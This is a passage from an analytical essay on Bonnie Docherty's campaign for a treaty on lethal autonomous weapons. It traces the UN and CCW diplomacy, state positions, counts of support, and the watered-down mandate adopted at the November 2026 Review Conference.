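On that point, the meeting went roughly as she had hoped. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life. Acheson (2025) reports in *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* that Malawi warned of killing driven by hatred "based on skin colour, gender, race".

Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any process parallel to the GGE in Geneva. Australia, speaking for a group of 21 states, also objected, saying that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the members, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Russia's opposition was predictable, but the 21 were a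 bigger problem for Docherty's plan because several of them were open to new rules and wanted to negotiate them in Geneva. On 5 September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

Similarly, the 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's set of elements with a view to future negotiations. The First Committee approved it that November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. After three resolutions in three years, the General Assembly had still not opened negotiations of its own.

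### Would a treaty without the military powers matter?

The main objection to leaving Geneva is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Human Rights Watch (2022) listed the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons as Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. If most of them stayed out, the treaty would mainly restrain governments that were not building the weapons.

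Docherty answered that a new process would be open to everyone, and that countries that produce the weapons sometimes take part. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them, as did two-thirds of those that had made or used them. She told the GGE in 2023 that a treaty could also influence governments that stayed out of it, by setting norms and "stigmatizing problematic technology or practices".

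A treaty could restrain countries that have not joined it in several ways. An army that fights alongside allies who have joined may have to leave the weapon at home. Manufacturers and banks may decide that the business is not worth the bad publicity, and a government that uses the weapon has to defend it in public. Docherty had some evidence for this effect. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that many of the 47 countries that had cluster munitions but had not joined the convention were phasing them out. Stigma was not necessarily the cause, since armies also retire old weapons that often fail to explode.

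Events since then have weakened the argument. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in March 2025. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have also withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty because they decided they might need mines. A stigma that weakens when governments feel threatened still has some value in calmer times, but it offers the least protection in the kind of war that Docherty is most worried about.

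Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than cluster munitions. Unexploded submunitions lie in a field for years, and an investigator like Docherty can photograph them. A drone that chose its own target may look the same as one that a pilot steered, and the only proof of the difference may be in software that the army controls. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could say that a person had chosen the target.

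The objection supports staying in the CCW only if continued talks in Geneva would eventually produce binding rules that the military powers accept. By 2025, more than a decade of talks there had produced none. If the alternative is no treaty at all, a treaty with little effect on countries that stay outside it is an improvement. It would bind its members, and a country that had not yet bought such weapons might decide not to buy them.

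### Asking Geneva for a mandate

In April 2025 Docherty was still calling for negotiations in a forum with "voting-based decision-making" and her three other features. On 28 January 2026 she spoke for Human Rights Watch at an online consultation the GGE's chair held with observers. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), she called the rolling text "a good basis for negotiations, not an end in itself". She instead asked the CCW's parties to adopt, at their Review Conference in November, a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. She asked them for a mandate again on 1 September.

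Docherty gave no reason in either statement for the change, so any account of her reasons is inference. The circumstances had certainly changed. In 2022 the GGE had nothing to negotiate from, but by 2026 it had a detailed draft with the combination of bans and regulations she wanted, and 42 states had said they were ready to start. The group's mandate was also about to run out, which gave the CCW the deadline it had lacked. Support kept growing after she spoke, and by September 76 states backed negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Those 70 were a majority of the treaty's members.

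The consensus rule, Docherty's main complaint in 2022, had not changed. After the 42-state declaration, Article 36, a British organisation that also campaigns for a treaty, had warned that it was "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations. Docherty had seen negotiations blocked in the same way in 2021.

She may have decided that Geneva now had a real chance, but it is at least as likely that she was asking for what her audience could give. France, Germany and others had refused to move the talks to New York, and without them a separate process would have lacked some of the richer and better-armed states that might join a treaty. Her earlier writing is consistent with this, since she had always treated the forum as a means to a treaty. In April 2025 she had urged governments to "seize every opportunity" to work towards one.

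The request also carried little risk for her. If the parties agreed, negotiations would begin, and if a few governments blocked a mandate that most others wanted, supporters of a separate process would have a much better case for leaving the CCW. Canada and Norway had both launched their treaty processes after a CCW Review Conference fell short.

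## How she read state positions, and what states decided in 2026

Docherty's request to the CCW's parties could succeed only if the governments that opposed a treaty gave way. She had explained their opposition in a January 2024 interview with The Harvard Gazette. Russia in particular opposed any action, she said, while the United States, the United Kingdom and some others supported non-binding rules. She said most countries in both groups were developing the technology and did not want "to give up the option to use it". She also thought a more conservative political climate worldwide had made disarmament harder.

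The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a similar division, with support growing for a combination of bans and regulations while a small group of states would prefer no limits at all. Docherty also claimed to know the reasons for this division.

### Why some states oppose a treaty

The governments themselves give other reasons. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty when the 2021 Review Conference failed to open negotiations, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The United States had pointed to possible benefits of the weapons, such as precision, and Russia also says that they have advantages. Israel considers existing law sufficient.

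Docherty was right about who the opponents are. Two EU diplomats told Politico in November 2026 that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules, as Stanciuc reports. Russia is also an opponent. Docherty's 2022 report had listed all seven countries except Japan as heavy investors in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

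This doesn't show that the stated reasons are a pretext. A government that sincerely believes autonomous weapons are more precise than soldiers has reason to build them and to oppose a ban, so it would behave as Docherty's explanation predicts. Her explanation also leaves out alliances. Belarus and North Korea, which were not on her list, have repeatedly voted with Russia against the General Assembly's resolutions, and loyalty to Russia may explain those votes better than any weapons programme of their own.

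The joint statement that Australia read out in New York in May 2025 is a harder case, because only three of its 21 signatories, Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom, were on the 2022 list. The others included Luxembourg, Latvia and Portugal, which are not leading developers of autonomous weapons. In the text, published by the Australian Mission to the United Nations, the signatories argue that the GGE has the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and offers the best chance of an outcome every state could accept. They also invite states outside the CCW to join it, as Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently done.

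Those are arguments against moving the talks, and the statement does not reject binding rules. It doesn't contradict Docherty, who was explaining why states wanted voluntary rules or none. But her explanation does not explain why a large group of governments helped keep the subject in Geneva, where the opponents had a veto. Some of the group's arguments have since become weaker. In the statement, the group praised the GGE as open to observers, but 18 months later Russia kept observers out of the CCW's Review Conference.

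### How many states support a treaty?

Docherty and the campaign often cited the number of governments on their side. The later figures come mostly from the campaign, Stop Killer Robots, and its research team, Automated Decision Research, which published *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign published one total in a briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and another during the Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) is the source for the vote in the General Assembly's First Committee.

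| Date | States | Source | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | At least 90 | Docherty | Support for a binding instrument |
| January 2024 | Over 100 | Docherty, in The Harvard Gazette | Support for a treaty with bans and regulations |
| August 2026 | 130 | Stop Killer Robots | Support for a binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Automated Decision Research | Readiness to negotiate from the GGE's text |
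| 29 October 2026 | 163 | Løvold | Votes for a resolution calling for negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | Stop Killer Robots | Support for a binding instrument midway through the Review Conference |

These numbers are not directly comparable. The total of 130 includes every state that has expressed general support for a binding instrument since the research team began monitoring. The 98 in November presumably refers to positions taken around the conference, in a forum that many UN members have not joined. If so, the lower number does not mean that 32 governments withdrew their support.

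The 76 states were willing to start negotiating from the GGE's text, but Automated Decision Research notes that some had not explicitly supported a legal instrument. France and Germany, for example, had joined the 2025 declaration of readiness, but in November 2026 neither was asking for a fully binding protocol. An unsigned Human Rights Watch article therefore overstated the support when it said that a record 76 states backed negotiations on "legally binding rules". The versions of the text that these states had endorsed also predated the cuts of early September.

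This group grew quickly. It had 46 members at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, partly because of the African Group's joint statement, and four more joined at the last GGE session.

A government can be open to a binding protocol as a possible result without wanting to start negotiating it now. Another might accept a protocol but still refuse to negotiate a treaty outside Geneva.

The First Committee resolution required the least of governments. It called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", without requiring that the instrument be binding. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, although three weeks later the EU diplomats named all four as resisting binding rules.

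In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution that referred only to future negotiations. The 2026 text contained a stronger demand and received seven more votes. Eight more states took part, so the share in favour stayed at about 92 per cent despite the stronger demand. The United States had become more opposed, however, since it was not among the three countries that voted against the Assembly's 2024 resolution.

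All these counts also weight every state equally, whether it joined a group statement or spent the week arguing over the text. By the morning of the last scheduled day of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea, which all resist binding rules, had spoken ten times or more in the formal meetings.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN secretary-general convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots put that majority at 65 and recommended this route if the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate. Seventy parties, more than that majority, were ready to negotiate, but some had not explicitly supported a legal instrument and might not agree to a conference on a protocol. Even if a majority convened a conference, it might be unable to adopt a treaty there over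 the objections of others.

### The proposals for a new mandate

Supporters of a treaty saw the Review Conference as their best opportunity. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly said it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. By the end of October, governments had two detailed proposals for negotiations.

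Seven countries from different regions made the more ambitious proposal. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference committee dealing with autonomous weapons, released the other proposal on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

The campaign demanded a one-year limit. It also said that any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol or did not specify its outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". In the First Committee, Norway called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt wanted a fixed timeframe. Belgium warned that failure would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to address contemporary threats. The CCW's parties had last adopted a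 new protocol in 2003.

Løvold reports that Russia and the United States had both said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began private consultations with the missions in Geneva on 28 October, the day before the vote in New York.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference began on 16 November with a dispute over whether observers could speak. The European Union attends as an observer, though its member states are parties. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia did object, and blocked the formal opening.

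In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that as a result the parties never formally adopted their agenda or rules of procedure and talked informally all week. Rauf partly blamed the EU, which he said many delegations considered disruptive and hypocritical for speaking strongly about Ukraine and saying little about Gaza. That may explain why Russia's objection found some sympathy, but Russia had already used objections to observers to disrupt the CCW's meetings in 2023 and 2024.

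The United States proposed five more years of talks aimed at optional guidelines. European states disagreed with one another. Ireland, Belgium and Austria wanted firm rules, while France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, and Britain resisted any binding rules.

Supporters of a treaty made concessions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators spent the night arguing over a few words and announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

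### What the new mandate requires

The decision instructs the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems during 2027 and 2028. The group has moved from writing the elements of a possible agreement to writing the agreement itself. Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

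The choice between the two verbs may not matter much in daily work, since delegates will argue over a draft either way. It will matter more at the end, when a government that dislikes the result can say it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

The mandate is also vague about what the instrument should contain. It places the instrument under international humanitarian law but no longer includes the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which Rauf says were removed at Russia's insistence. Thöni still told AFP that the task was to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That is close to the two-tier treaty Docherty wants, but it is the president's interpretation, and Russia could answer that the parties deliberately removed the phrase.

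The text does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the GGE could propose binding or optional rules. It must report back in 2028. A recommendation for binding rules would need consensus in the group, and a protocol would then need consensus among the parties.

| | Task | Period | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate for 25 days | 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Schialer | Negotiate for 30 days | 2027–2028 | Draft protocol |
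| United States | Continue talks | Five years | Optional guidelines |
| Adopted decision | "Elaborate" by consensus | 2027–2028 | Instrument of undecided legal force |

The parties kept Schialer's timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The timetable matters because five more years of talks would have lasted until 2031.

Docherty had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, but the parties' decision commits them to neither negotiations nor a binding result. It also falls short of the standards in her 2022 report. The parties have set a date for a report but not for a treaty, a single objector can still block a decision, and they have not agreed on whether they are writing a treaty.

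The decision also weakens the compromise in her September statement for Human Rights Watch, which postponed both the references to human rights law and the ban on systems that target people. Supporters can still raise both while the GGE elaborates its instrument. But because the decision drops "prohibitions and restrictions" and names humanitarian law as the framework, opponents can argue that neither belongs in the instrument.

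### How the participants judged it

Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He said it showed that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). He had just presided over the talks and had good reason to present them as a success, but the parties did agree on a new task after a week in which they could not agree on an agenda.

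The outcome fell well short of what António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had requested. In a video message to the conference, he had asked for movement towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase that Russia had removed. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result.

The campaign called the mandate "watered-down" and said it offered no clear path to a binding instrument. By the standard the campaign had set in October, states should have rejected the mandate. Verity Coyle, the deputy arms director at Human Rights Watch, told AFP that the outcome was "disappointing" and that the technology was "racing ahead". Neither AFP nor Reuters quoted Docherty, and Coyle's comments don't show what Docherty thought.

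Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compared the decision with. The decision improves on the GGE's 2023 mandate and is much better than the American plan, but it is weaker than Schialer's draft, which was already slower than the campaign wanted. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".
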